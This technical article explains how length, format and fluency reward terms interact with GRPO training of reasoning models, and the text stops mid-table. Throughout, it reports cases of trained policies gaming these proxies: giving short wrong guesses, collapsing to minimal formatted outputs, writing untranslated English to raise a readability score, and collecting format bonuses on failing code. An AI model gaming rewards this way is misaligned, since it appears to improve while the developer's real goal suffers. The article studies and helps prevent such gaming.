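# Length, format and fluency rewards in the training of reasoning models: how policies exploit them and how to prevent it

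## What the reward terms are and why developers add them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Most of the score is for getting the answer right, but developers often add smaller scores for short responses, a required format or readable text. Each added score is an easily computed proxy for a quality the developer wants, so a model can sometimes raise the score without improving that quality.

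### From a prompt to an update

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem whose answer the developer already knows. The model being trained is called the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a probability distribution over possible responses. It generates several responses to the prompt, called rollouts, which differ because the software draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from the model's probabilities. A checker then compares each final answer with the known one or, for a programming task, runs the code against test cases, and gives each rollout a correctness reward, usually 1 or 0. Finally, an update adjusts the model's weights to make the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less probable.

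*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek-AI that many later projects set out to replicate, shows how large a training run can be. At each step, the developers sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per rollout that they later doubled. Over 10,400 steps, their first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a math competition for American high school students.

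The update rule in that run was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how good a response is. GRPO drops the second network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. If a group of $G$ rollouts earns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

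A positive advantage makes a rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger magnitude means a stronger update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a group of four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.41, so the advantages are roughly 0.9, −1.5, −0.3 and 0.9. The half-correct rollout gets a negative advantage because the other three averaged higher. If all four had been fully correct, every difference from the mean would be zero and correctness would not affect the update, so even a small extra reward for brevity would determine its direction.

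GRPO discourages large policy changes in two ways. It clips the update, which limits how much one step can gain by changing a rollout's probability, and it subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution moves away from that of a frozen reference model. DeepSeek-AI used a low penalty coefficient of 0.001. It also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to keep the policy near its starting point.

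### What each added term is for

Written out, the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum:

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{correct}}(x,y) + \sum_k w_k R_k(x,y)$$

Each $R_k$ is an auxiliary term and each $w_k$ is its weight; a penalty is a term with negative values. GRPO computes advantages only from the total, so two rollouts with the same total get the same advantage even if their individual terms differ.

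Developers add length terms because generating tokens costs money, both in training and whenever someone uses the model. A policy rewarded only for correct answers tends to write longer and longer responses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily through training although no reward term encouraged length, and much of the growth seems to have been useful, since the model checked its work and tried other approaches. Some of the growth is waste, at least in other models. A length penalty lowers the reward for longer responses, and developers hope the policy will cut the waste first.

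Format terms reward the policy for laying out its output as instructed. The checker is a program that has to find the answer before it can grade it, so developers ask for the answer in a box or after a fixed marker. They also ask for tags around the reasoning trace so that software can store or analyse it separately. A format bonus may not always be needed. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the DeepSeek result, cites a finding by Hu and colleagues that a policy with a well-designed prompt and only a correctness reward learns the layout quickly. This makes sense because an answer the checker cannot find earns no reward.

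Fluency is the vaguest of the three aims. A correctness reward does not measure whether a reader can follow the trace, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero began mixing English and Chinese within a single response. A fluency reward in the strict sense scores text by the probability that a frozen language model assigns to it. Rules that need less computation serve the same purpose by counting words in the wrong language or looking for repeated phrases.

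### Two recipes from January 2025

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models, which are networks trained to predict a quality score, because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, it added a language-consistency reward, which is the fraction of words in the trace that are in the target language. In a test on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, language mixing grew worse during training unless this reward was included, in which case consistency held steady. Adding the reward left mathematics scores about level and lowered coding scores slightly.

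The same month saw a recipe that priced length. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, the report on a model from the company Moonshot AI, described responses that kept growing during training, which they called overthinking, and they wanted to rein in the cost. Their length reward compares each rollout with the shortest and longest in its group. With $\ell_i$ for the length of rollout $i$, they compute

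$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

A correct rollout receives $\lambda_i$, and a wrong one receives the lower of $\lambda_i$ and zero. For rollouts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, $\lambda$ is 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The shortest rollout gains half a point if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, while the longest loses half a point either way. A wrong answer therefore never earns a bonus for being short. This rule was an early step toward what later work calls a gated reward. Du and colleagues weighted the term before adding it, and they left it out of the first phase of training because it could slow early learning.

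### How the mixtures look in 2026

Sums of this kind are still routine, but their weights vary widely. Some projects keep the additional terms small. *MAGE* (2026), on language agents that play games and complete tasks, gives a reward of 10 for success and −10 for failure. It subtracts 0.5 for an invalid action and applies a length penalty that rises from 0 at half the maximum response length to 1 at the maximum, so the length penalty alone cannot make a failure score higher than a success. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026), on models that reason about images, weights correctness at 1.0 and each of two layout checks at 0.1. *VIG* (2026) uses the same two weights but adds, at full weight, a term that rewards reasoning that depends on the image and not just on the preceding text. It reports shorter traces as a by-product, although its sum has no length penalty.

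In other setups, bonuses make up a large share of the total reward. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), a correct answer to a grade-school mathematics problem earns 2.0 points, and five bonuses for features such as complete tags and a non-empty trace add up to another 1.7. For programming, passing all the tests earns 1.0, while tags, valid syntax, a non-empty trace and sufficient complexity are together worth 2.1. A program that fails its tests can therefore earn more from the bonuses than it would have gained by passing the tests. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) has a maximum reward of 7.5, of which a correct answer without tags or marked steps earns 4.1. Part of the remaining 3.4 depends on the number of calculation steps in the trace, with full marks for more than four.

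Length terms also vary in form. *Read Before You Use* (2026) starts deducting points when an answer is more than twice as long as the reference answer, and the deduction reaches its maximum of 0.5 at four times the length. A fully correct answer of that length therefore scores 0.5, the same as a concise answer that is half right. *Thinking-while-speaking* (2026) concerns a system that reasons in short bursts while it talks. Its reward includes nearly every kind of term, with scores for accuracy, linguistic quality, and layout and length combined. Each burst has a target length, and the combined layout and length score falls to zero if the burst is 50% shorter or longer than the target.

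Some of these rewards include safeguards against exploitation. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give one point for the right answer and one for the right layout, but withhold the layout point unless the reasoning is at least 100 characters long. Otherwise the policy could write a perfunctory phrase in the reasoning section and go straight to the answer. The instruction-following reward for the Arabic-centric model in *Jais 3* (2026) starts from the share of the prompt's constraints that an answer meets, then subtracts penalties for repetition, for answers that are too short or too long, and for letters in the wrong script. Severe failures cap the total reward. The developers added these penalties and the cap because they regard even rule-based rewards as open to abuse.

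### What counts as gaming

Proxy gaming means raising a measured reward, the proxy, in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the objective it stands for. Most of the literature calls this reward hacking. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that the correctness reward is itself a proxy, since a lucky guess with an invented justification receives the same reward as a sound derivation. DeepSeek-AI saw a clear case when it trained on a neural reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell.

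Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions, say the true one and the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The proxy reward and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. The proxy reward therefore ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have those two rooms cleaned.

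The same test applies to a length penalty. Suppose one policy solves 80% of problems using 4,000 tokens on average, another solves 70% using 1,000, and the reward deducts 0.05 per thousand tokens. The first policy scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 and the second scores 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, so training favors the policy that solves fewer problems. If the developer cares only about accuracy, the pair formed by accuracy and this reward is hackable.

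Almost every pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that choose at random among actions, as language models do), a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. A stochastic policy can mix behaviors in any proportion, and its return is the weighted average of theirs, so any disagreement about the relative worth of two behaviors can become a disagreement about which policy is better. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this definition is too strict to be useful, and that a workable one needs a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) restates the resulting definition, which requires the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward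 on the behavior of a reference policy. Hacking then means that optimizing the proxy yields a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

The later definition is more practical for judging a reasoning model, but the result depends heavily on the reference. If the reference is the model before training, nearly any run that learned to solve problems will pass, even one in which a length penalty halved the possible gain. A second run trained on correctness alone is a more informative reference.

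### How a proxy goes wrong

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) classifies bad proxies by the kind of mistake in them. A misweighted proxy rewards the right things but gives them the wrong relative weights. The programming reward that gives 1.0 point for passing the tests and 2.1 points for extras looks like an example. Its designers presumably want both working code and tidy layout, but don't want the extras to count more than twice as much as passing the tests.

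An ontological error occurs when the reward measures a different quantity from the one intended. In a simulated motorway junction, the reward was average speed but the goal was short journeys, and the larger policies learned to stop cars on the slip road so that traffic on the main road never had to slow down. Fluency rewards carry the same risk when they measure probability under a frozen model instead of readability, because a sentence repeated ten times is highly probable but adds no new information.

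A scope error occurs when a reward measures the right quantity over too little of the output. *Jais 3* applies length penalties only to the answer, after the reasoning trace has closed. This is a reasonable way to discourage padded answers, but it would be a scope error if the goal were to reduce the total number of tokens generated, because the policy could move words from the answer into the trace without penalty.

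The researchers tried nine such proxies in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game, and five of them lowered the true reward. They classified the proxies by type of error, and harm occurred in one of the four misweighting cases, three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. These results suggest that getting a weight slightly wrong may be less harmful than measuring the wrong thing, though nine cases from outside language modeling can't establish which mistake is worst. Most of the proxies correlated strongly with the true reward, so a strong correlation at the start of a run is only weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimize.

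### Gaming and trade-offs

Developers may accept a fall in accuracy as a trade-off, so the fall does not by itself prove gaming. If a length penalty takes a model from 80% to 79% accuracy and halves the tokens it uses, many developers would gladly accept the result. Their objective is something like accuracy minus a constant times the number of tokens, and by that standard the model improved. DeepSeek-AI accepted a similar trade-off with its language-consistency reward. It measured a small loss in coding performance and kept the reward because it made the output more readable.

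Such a case is a trade-off rather than gaming if the developer knows about the loss and would accept it again, and if the gain is in what the developer wanted and not only in the measure of it. The second condition is easy to overlook, since DeepSeek-AI's test tracked language consistency, and a trace written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow. Token counts are a safer measure because the developer pays for tokens. The one-point loss still needs a closer look, because on a test set made up mostly of easy problems, a policy that no longer attempts the hard ones may lose only a point on average. If the developer would have refused that loss, it is not a trade-off, however good the averages look. The surest way to know is to decide before the run how much accuracy the developer would give up for shorter responses, and on which problems.

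## How a sum of rewards becomes a training signal

A developer who has decided how much accuracy to give up for shorter responses has to write a reward that makes the same tradeoff. When the reward adds a weighted length term to an accuracy term, the weight determines how much accuracy can be lost for a given reduction in length. GRPO then rescales the sum within each group of rollouts, and in some groups this cancels the weight.

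### The break-even rule

Suppose a policy solves a share $p$ of its problems and collects an auxiliary bonus that averages $b$ per response. If the bonus has weight $w$, the policy's average reward is $p + wb$. Now compare long answers, with accuracy $p_L$ and average bonus $b_L$, to short ones, with $p_S$ and $b_S$. Moving from long to short raises the average reward whenever

$$p_L - p_S < w\,(b_S - b_L)$$

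Shorter answers pay, in other words, as long as the loss in accuracy is smaller than the weight times the gain in the bonus. The simplest case is a bonus of 1 for any response within a token limit and 0 for the rest. If long answers always exceed the limit and short ones never do, the gain is 1 and the reward tolerates an accuracy loss of up to $w$. The totals for single responses are:

| Response | Total at weight 1 | Total at weight 0.25 |
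|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 2 | 1.25 |
| Long and right | 1 | 1 |
| Short and wrong | 1 | 0.25 |
| Long and wrong | 0 | 0 |

When the length reward has weight 1, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both earn a total of 1. A policy that gives a short guess for every problem therefore earns at least 1 per response, while a policy that writes long answers earns at most 1, even if every answer is correct. GRPO cannot distinguish the short wrong answer from the long correct one because it receives only the totals. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that this limitation holds for any weighted sum.

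With a length-reward weight of 0.25, the policy gains by shortening its answers if accuracy falls by less than 25 points. The policy can write differently for different prompts, so this rule applies to each problem separately. Hard problems fare worst because a short answer that is always wrong earns more than long answers that are right less than 25% of the time. For example, if half the problems in a training set were easy (95% solved with long answers, 93% with short ones) and half were hard (15% and 0%), shortening would raise the reward on both halves. Overall accuracy would drop from 55% to 46.5%, with the hard half accounting for 7.5 of the 8.5 points lost.

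The same rule applies to other length terms. If 40% of the long answers already fit within the limit, the bonus rises by only 0.6, so with a weight of 0.25, shortening the answers raises the total reward only if it loses less than 15 points. With a per-token penalty, the gain is the number of tokens saved. At a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, saving 3,000 tokens outweighs any loss of less than 15 points, which is why the 10-point loss in the earlier example raised the total reward. This is fine if the developer wants that trade-off, but a weight of 1 chosen because it is a round number probably doesn't produce the one they want.

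### Groups in which the weight cancels

The break-even rule identifies which policy has the higher average reward. GRPO's updates don't follow that average exactly, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose every rollout in a group is right, so that rollout $i$ earns $1 + w b_i$. The mean is $1 + w\bar{b}$ and the standard deviation is $w s_b$, where $s_b$ is the standard deviation of the bonus, so the advantage is

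$$A_i = \frac{w\,(b_i - \bar{b})}{w\,s_b} = \frac{b_i - \bar{b}}{s_b}$$

The weight no longer appears. The same happens if every rollout is wrong, because the constant is then 0 instead of 1 and also drops out.

When all four rollouts in a group are correct but only three are within the token limit, the three short ones each get an advantage of 0.58 and the long one gets −1.73, whether the length reward's weight is 1 or 0.001. Under a correctness reward alone, one wrong answer among three right ones also gets −1.73, so GRPO discourages the long correct answer as strongly as it would a mistake.

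Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derived this cancellation for a bonus that favors particular patterns of confidence in the reasoning trace. They had no reference answers, so they rewarded agreement with the group's most common answer. The bonus could change a reward by at most 0.05, while the rewards for agreeing and disagreeing answers differed by about 2. In a unanimous group, the bonus still produced advantages of ordinary size, even if the answer was wrong, whereas the answer reward alone would have produced none. Their software adds one millionth to the standard deviation to avoid division by zero, so the bonus's weight would have to be about that small before the cancellation failed. They also note that the size of an update depends on other factors besides the advantages, including clipping and the KL penalty.

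Uniform groups occur mostly on very easy and very hard problems. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and its rollouts are independent, a group of 16 is uniform with probability $p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$. This probability is 44% when $p$ is 0.95 or 0.05, 85% when $p$ is 0.99, and close to zero when $p$ is 0.5. The share of groups with only correct rollouts therefore grows as the policy learns to solve the problems in its training set.

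When every rollout in a group is right, a length bonus can produce a larger update than a correctness reward does in a group with both right and wrong rollouts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO's update for a prompt is the difference between the average gradient directions of the right and wrong rollouts, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This multiplier is 0.5 when half the rollouts are right, 0.24 when 15 of 16 are right, and 0 when all get the same reward. After GRPO's rescaling, an all-right group with a 0/1 length bonus behaves like a group with 0/1 rewards. If half its rollouts are short enough to earn the bonus, its multiplier is 0.5, about twice that of the 15-of-16 group under a correctness reward alone.

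When every answer in a group is correct, this pressure mostly shortens answers to easy problems, which is roughly what the developer wanted. But it also favors shorter wrong answers when the whole group is wrong, even though those problems may need longer attempts.

A bonus can also have no effect. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a bonus that multiplies the reward of every correct rollout in a group by the same factor. Both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation scale by that factor, so the advantages do not change. A bonus can affect the update only through differences within a group.

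### Experiments with small weights

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation directly, though not with a length term. The models did household tasks in a text-based simulator, with a reward of 10 for success and a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. The final success rate was 1% or lower with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the extra reward, compared with 49.5% without it. A policy that collapsed this way predicted its next observation perfectly and completed no tasks. The tenfold range of weights made no visible difference to the outcome or to the size of the advantages. Wang's software rescaled rewards across up to 200 individual steps, which allows much larger advantages than rescaling across a group of 16 whole responses, so a length bonus may do less damage.

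*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for length. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, was trained with a bonus for short correct answers and a separate length term for wrong ones. With weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 on the term for wrong answers, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 88.8% to between 62% and 66%, with no consistent trend across the three weights. Cancellation would explain why even the smallest weight did harm.

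But one of the two runs with that weight at zero also collapsed, to 59.6%. The paper's reward formula also deducts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, whereas its theory assumes the reverse. Lee and colleagues blame advantages that grow without limit as the lengths in a group converge, but in a group of two wrong rollouts, their formula gives each an advantage of exactly 1 in magnitude, however close the lengths are. The problem is instead that a difference of one token counts as much as a difference of a thousand in such a group.

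### Dropping the division or filtering the groups

Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantage in a uniform group is $w(b_i - \bar{b})$, which is proportional to the weight. The long correct answer in the group of four gets an advantage of −0.19 at a weight of 0.25 and almost zero at 0.001. The break-even rule then also gives the direction of the average update. In Wang's experiment, removing the division alone restored success to 51.6%, about the same as the 52.6% of a run that had neither the extra reward nor the division.

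When the reward measures only correctness, the choice of normalization may matter little. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared four variants of GRPO's normalization on grade-school mathematics, using a model with about a billion parameters. Average accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, close to the 52.6% of standard GRPO. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation helps when differences in reward are reliable and hurts when they are small and noisy, because it amplifies the noise. A program can count tokens exactly, but a difference of 20 tokens between two correct solutions is often due to chance, so when every solution in a group is correct and the reward includes a length term, the division can easily amplify noise.

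Dropping the division can also weaken a reward term that depended on it. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, using a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format bonus of 0 or 1. The share of outputs with the required format was 76% with the division and zero without it, although tool-calling accuracy was nearly the same (30.2% with, 29.3% without). Liu and colleagues describe this as instability. Another possible reason is that the division had been enlarging the format bonus in groups where correctness hardly varied, and that without it the bonus was too small to have much effect alongside a correctness reward with six times its range.

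The alternative is to remove groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong from training. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does this and samples other prompts instead. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses DAPO rather than GRPO for training with length penalties. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) also filters out groups in which most rollouts, such as 15 of 16, earn the maximum reward, because longer correct answers in these groups can receive negative advantages.

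Filtering wastes data. Wang kept the division but dropped the groups in which every attempt failed. This prevented the collapse and brought the success rate to 39.6%, about ten points below the baseline, but the filter removed between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step. Dropping the groups in which every attempt succeeded would also deprive a length term of useful data, because those groups come from the problems on which shorter answers are least likely to reduce accuracy.

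A developer who filters also has to compare the rewards for correctness, not the total rewards. A filter that compares total rewards will keep a group whose responses are all right but differ in length, and the weight cancels in such a group. Judging by the settings that Liu and colleagues list for their mathematics runs, their filter probably compared total rewards and so kept these groups.

### Groups with both right and wrong answers

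When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the weight does not cancel, but its effect depends on how much each term varies. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that when terms are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between a term and the advantage equals the term's standard deviation divided by that of the total. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts are right and half are short, independently of correctness. With a weight of 1 on the length term, the correlation with the advantage is about 0.90 for length and 0.44 for correctness. With a weight of 0.25, it is 0.46 for length and 0.89 for correctness. If only half the rollouts were right, the correlation for length at weight 0.25 would be 0.24. A fixed weight therefore gives length more influence on the advantage as the policy gets more accurate, as long as lengths still vary.

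Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect in English-to-Japanese translation, where they rewarded both accuracy and readability. With a small Llama model, GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One output was a simple sentence entirely in English, and it scored 0.99 for readability.

A correct answer can receive a negative advantage in a mixed group too, as *GDEPO* (2026) proves for sums of this kind. Suppose the length weight is 0.25 and, of 16 rollouts, 8 are short and right, 7 are long and right, and 1 is long and wrong. The average reward is 1.0625, and a long right answer earns 1, so its advantage is about −0.21. The wrong answer's advantage is about −3.5, so correctness still has the larger influence, but training also makes the seven long right answers less likely.

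*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) objects to another feature of mixed groups, which arises when the reward penalizes only correct answers for length. Wrong answers then count as zero in the group's average length penalty. If a quarter of the rollouts are correct and average 4,000 tokens, GRPO in effect compares each correct answer with a baseline of 1,000 tokens, so it penalizes even correct answers of average length. The objection is sound, but the low baseline reduces the advantage of every correct answer by the same amount. Before any rescaling, the advantages of two correct answers still differ only by the penalty on the difference in their lengths.

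### Two rollouts and two rewards

Liu and colleagues show how much information the rescaling discards with the smallest possible example. Two rollouts can each earn two rewards of 0 or 1, say for correctness and for length, so each total is 0, 1 or 2. They use the sample standard deviation, which gives the following advantages:

| Totals of the two rollouts | Advantages |
|---|---|
| (0, 1), (0, 2) or (1, 2) | (−0.7071, 0.7071) |
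| (0, 0), (1, 1) or (2, 2) | (0, 0) |

In a group of two rollouts, one that earns both rewards while the other earns neither gets the same advantage as one that wins by a single point. Liu and colleagues argue that the rollout that earns both should get a stronger update. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages for (0, 2) would be twice those for (0, 1), but with more rollouts or more rewards, they found that removing the division preserved only slightly more distinctions between reward combinations.

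*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. This changes the break-even rule. Suppose long answers solve a problem 60% of the time and short ones 20%. At a length weight of 0.25, long answers earn more on average, 0.60 against 0.45. But when a group contains one answer of each kind, the long one gets the higher reward only if it is right and the short one is wrong, which happens 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the time. The short answer gets the higher reward the other 52% of the time, so the average update favors short answers even though they earn less on average. Any weight between 0 and 1 gives the same result. Larger groups keep more information about the size of the differences, so the effect should be weaker in a typical group of 16.

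The advantages for (1, 1) are zero for a different reason. If one rollout is long and right and the other is short and wrong, their totals are equal before any rescaling. Liu and colleagues propose rescaling each reward separately before adding them, but this does not break the tie when the weights are equal. If every total is 1, one reward is always 1 minus the other, so their rescaled values cancel exactly. This includes three rollouts with totals of (1, 1, 1), which they cite as a case where their method produces nonzero advantages. Only changing the weights or the rewards themselves can break the tie.

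### How the length reward came first

Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems. They gave equal weight to a reward for a correct answer and a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. The policy was earning nearly all of the length reward within about 100 of the 500 steps, while correctness dipped. The same happened when they rescaled each reward separately, so GRPO's handling of the sum can't be the only cause. At equal weights a short answer never earns less than a long one, and a policy learns to stop early much more easily than it learns to solve harder problems.

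Correctness then recovered. Once nearly every rollout fits within the limit, the length reward is the same for all of them and no longer affects the advantages, so correctness determines the update. Under GRPO, correctness declined again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply even though the average length reward stayed close to its maximum. Under separate rescaling, the decline was milder or absent, and correctness kept improving.

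Lowering the weight on length looks like the obvious fix. Liu and colleagues tried it on the larger DeepSeek-R1-7B, holding the correctness weight at 1. These are the results for standard GRPO:

| Length weight | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | MATH responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 26.0% |
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
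| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 0.5% |

Only the lowest weight clearly changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and only on AIME, the harder of the two tests. Even then, more than 95% of responses stayed within the limit. AIME accuracy rose slightly with each reduction in the weight, by 3.1 points in total, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so this is a gain of about one problem.

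Liu and colleagues conclude that a weight must be small enough to make up for the difference in difficulty between the two rewards. More precisely, by the break-even rule, lowering a weight has no effect on a problem until the weight falls below the accuracy that a short answer would lose. On most MATH problems that loss is probably well under 25 points, so every weight in the table rewards the same behavior. Cancellation in uniform groups may have further reduced the sweep's effect. Weights of 0.1 or 0.02 would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the sweep stopped at 0.25.

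### Weights on accuracy and length

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, varied both weights and got a less orderly result. Their length reward goes only to correct answers and is highest for the shortest correct one in the group, so a short wrong answer can never beat a right one. They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. The rows below run from the lowest ratio of length weight to accuracy weight to the highest:

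| Accuracy weight | Length weight | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 58.9% | 6,091 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 62.4% | 5,084 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 62.4% | 5,720 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 61.8% | 4,110 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 63.3% | 3,462 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 60.3% | 5,686 |

The token counts here are plain averages over the five tests. The paper's averages are lower, but the order of the settings is the same. Roughly equal weights gave the shortest responses. Raising either weight to 1.5 gave longer responses than using no length reward. Raising the length weight to 1.5 also reduced accuracy.

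Han and colleagues argue that when accuracy has the larger weight, the policy writes more because longer traces are more likely to reach the right answer. When length has the larger weight, they argue, the length reward has less influence than its weight implies because it varies smoothly over a smaller range, while the accuracy reward jumps between 0 and 1.

A mismatch of scale does not explain this table well, although the result on standard deviations shows that one can occur in any sum. With the constants that Han and colleagues report, their length reward for correct answers ranges from 0.05 to 1.19, which is slightly wider than the range of the accuracy reward. If the length reward were too weak, raising its weight from 0.9 to 1.5 should have shortened the responses, but they grew by about 1,600 tokens. The table gives one result per setting, so chance differences between runs may account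 for part of the pattern, and a developer would need to repeat the runs before using the table to choose a weight.

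## Choosing a length penalty, and how each form is exploited

A developer has to choose a formula for the length penalty as well as a weight. Each common formula gives the policy a different way to gain reward without solving more problems. Response length also changes without a penalty, partly because of how GRPO computes its loss.

### Why responses grow without a penalty

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, then averages the loss over the rollout's tokens, so each token in a rollout of length $\ell_i$ has a weight of $A_i/\ell_i$. Suppose two wrong rollouts, one with 1,000 tokens and one with 4,000, both have an advantage of −1. The weight per token is −0.001 in the shorter rollout and −0.00025 in the longer one, so training discourages each token of the longer one only a quarter as strongly. Among correct rollouts, the same division favors shorter ones.

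Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO, which drops the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. In their runs, the change stopped wrong responses from growing ever longer. They also found the division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, although PPO's formula does not contain it.

The net effect depends on the mix of right and wrong rollouts. On a hard training set most rollouts are wrong, so the bias lengthens responses until most of the policy's attempts are correct, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025). *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias as minor in GRPO, where right and wrong rollouts roughly balance. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that compares the probabilities of whole responses.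 In GSPO, correct rollouts dominate the update and responses get steadily shorter.

There are few direct measurements. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while right answers stayed at 212. That change is small and was measured on only 100 problems. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives better evidence because it compares training on both right and wrong responses with training on right ones alone. Including the wrong responses made the outputs longer.

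Correcting the loss doesn't remove the need for length control. *DAPO* (2025) divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight and penalizes long stretches of gibberish in full. The change added only one point on AIME 2024, though it made training more stable. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) used this loss without a length penalty to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. The trained model's responses to AIME 2024 problems averaged over 12,000 tokens, nearly twice as long as those of the paper's most accurate policy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses gradually lengthen without becoming more accurate. That is a sensible first step, since it takes one line of code and removes a bias that a penalty would otherwise have to offset.

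Response length can also collapse when the reward depends only on the answer and its format. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to pick the better of two research ideas. After about 23,000 steps, its responses grew sharply and its reward dropped. The responses then shrank to 9 tokens, just enough for the required format and the label. The reward returned to its earlier level, so the policy could score as well on this task without reasoning as with it.

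### A charge for every token

The simplest penalty deducts a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each token:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda\,\ell$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each token saved adds $\lambda$ to the reward on any problem, whether or not the answer is right. The policy can exploit this by reasoning less and making more mistakes, up to the point where cutting another token would lose as much expected reward for correctness as it saves in length penalty.

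Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, ran this penalty as a baseline. They started from Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that they had already fine-tuned on worked solutions to grade-school problems, and trained it for 50 steps of GRPO with $\lambda = 0.005$. The reward columns below apply the formula to their averages on four sets of word problems:

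| Test | Accuracy | Average tokens | Average reward |
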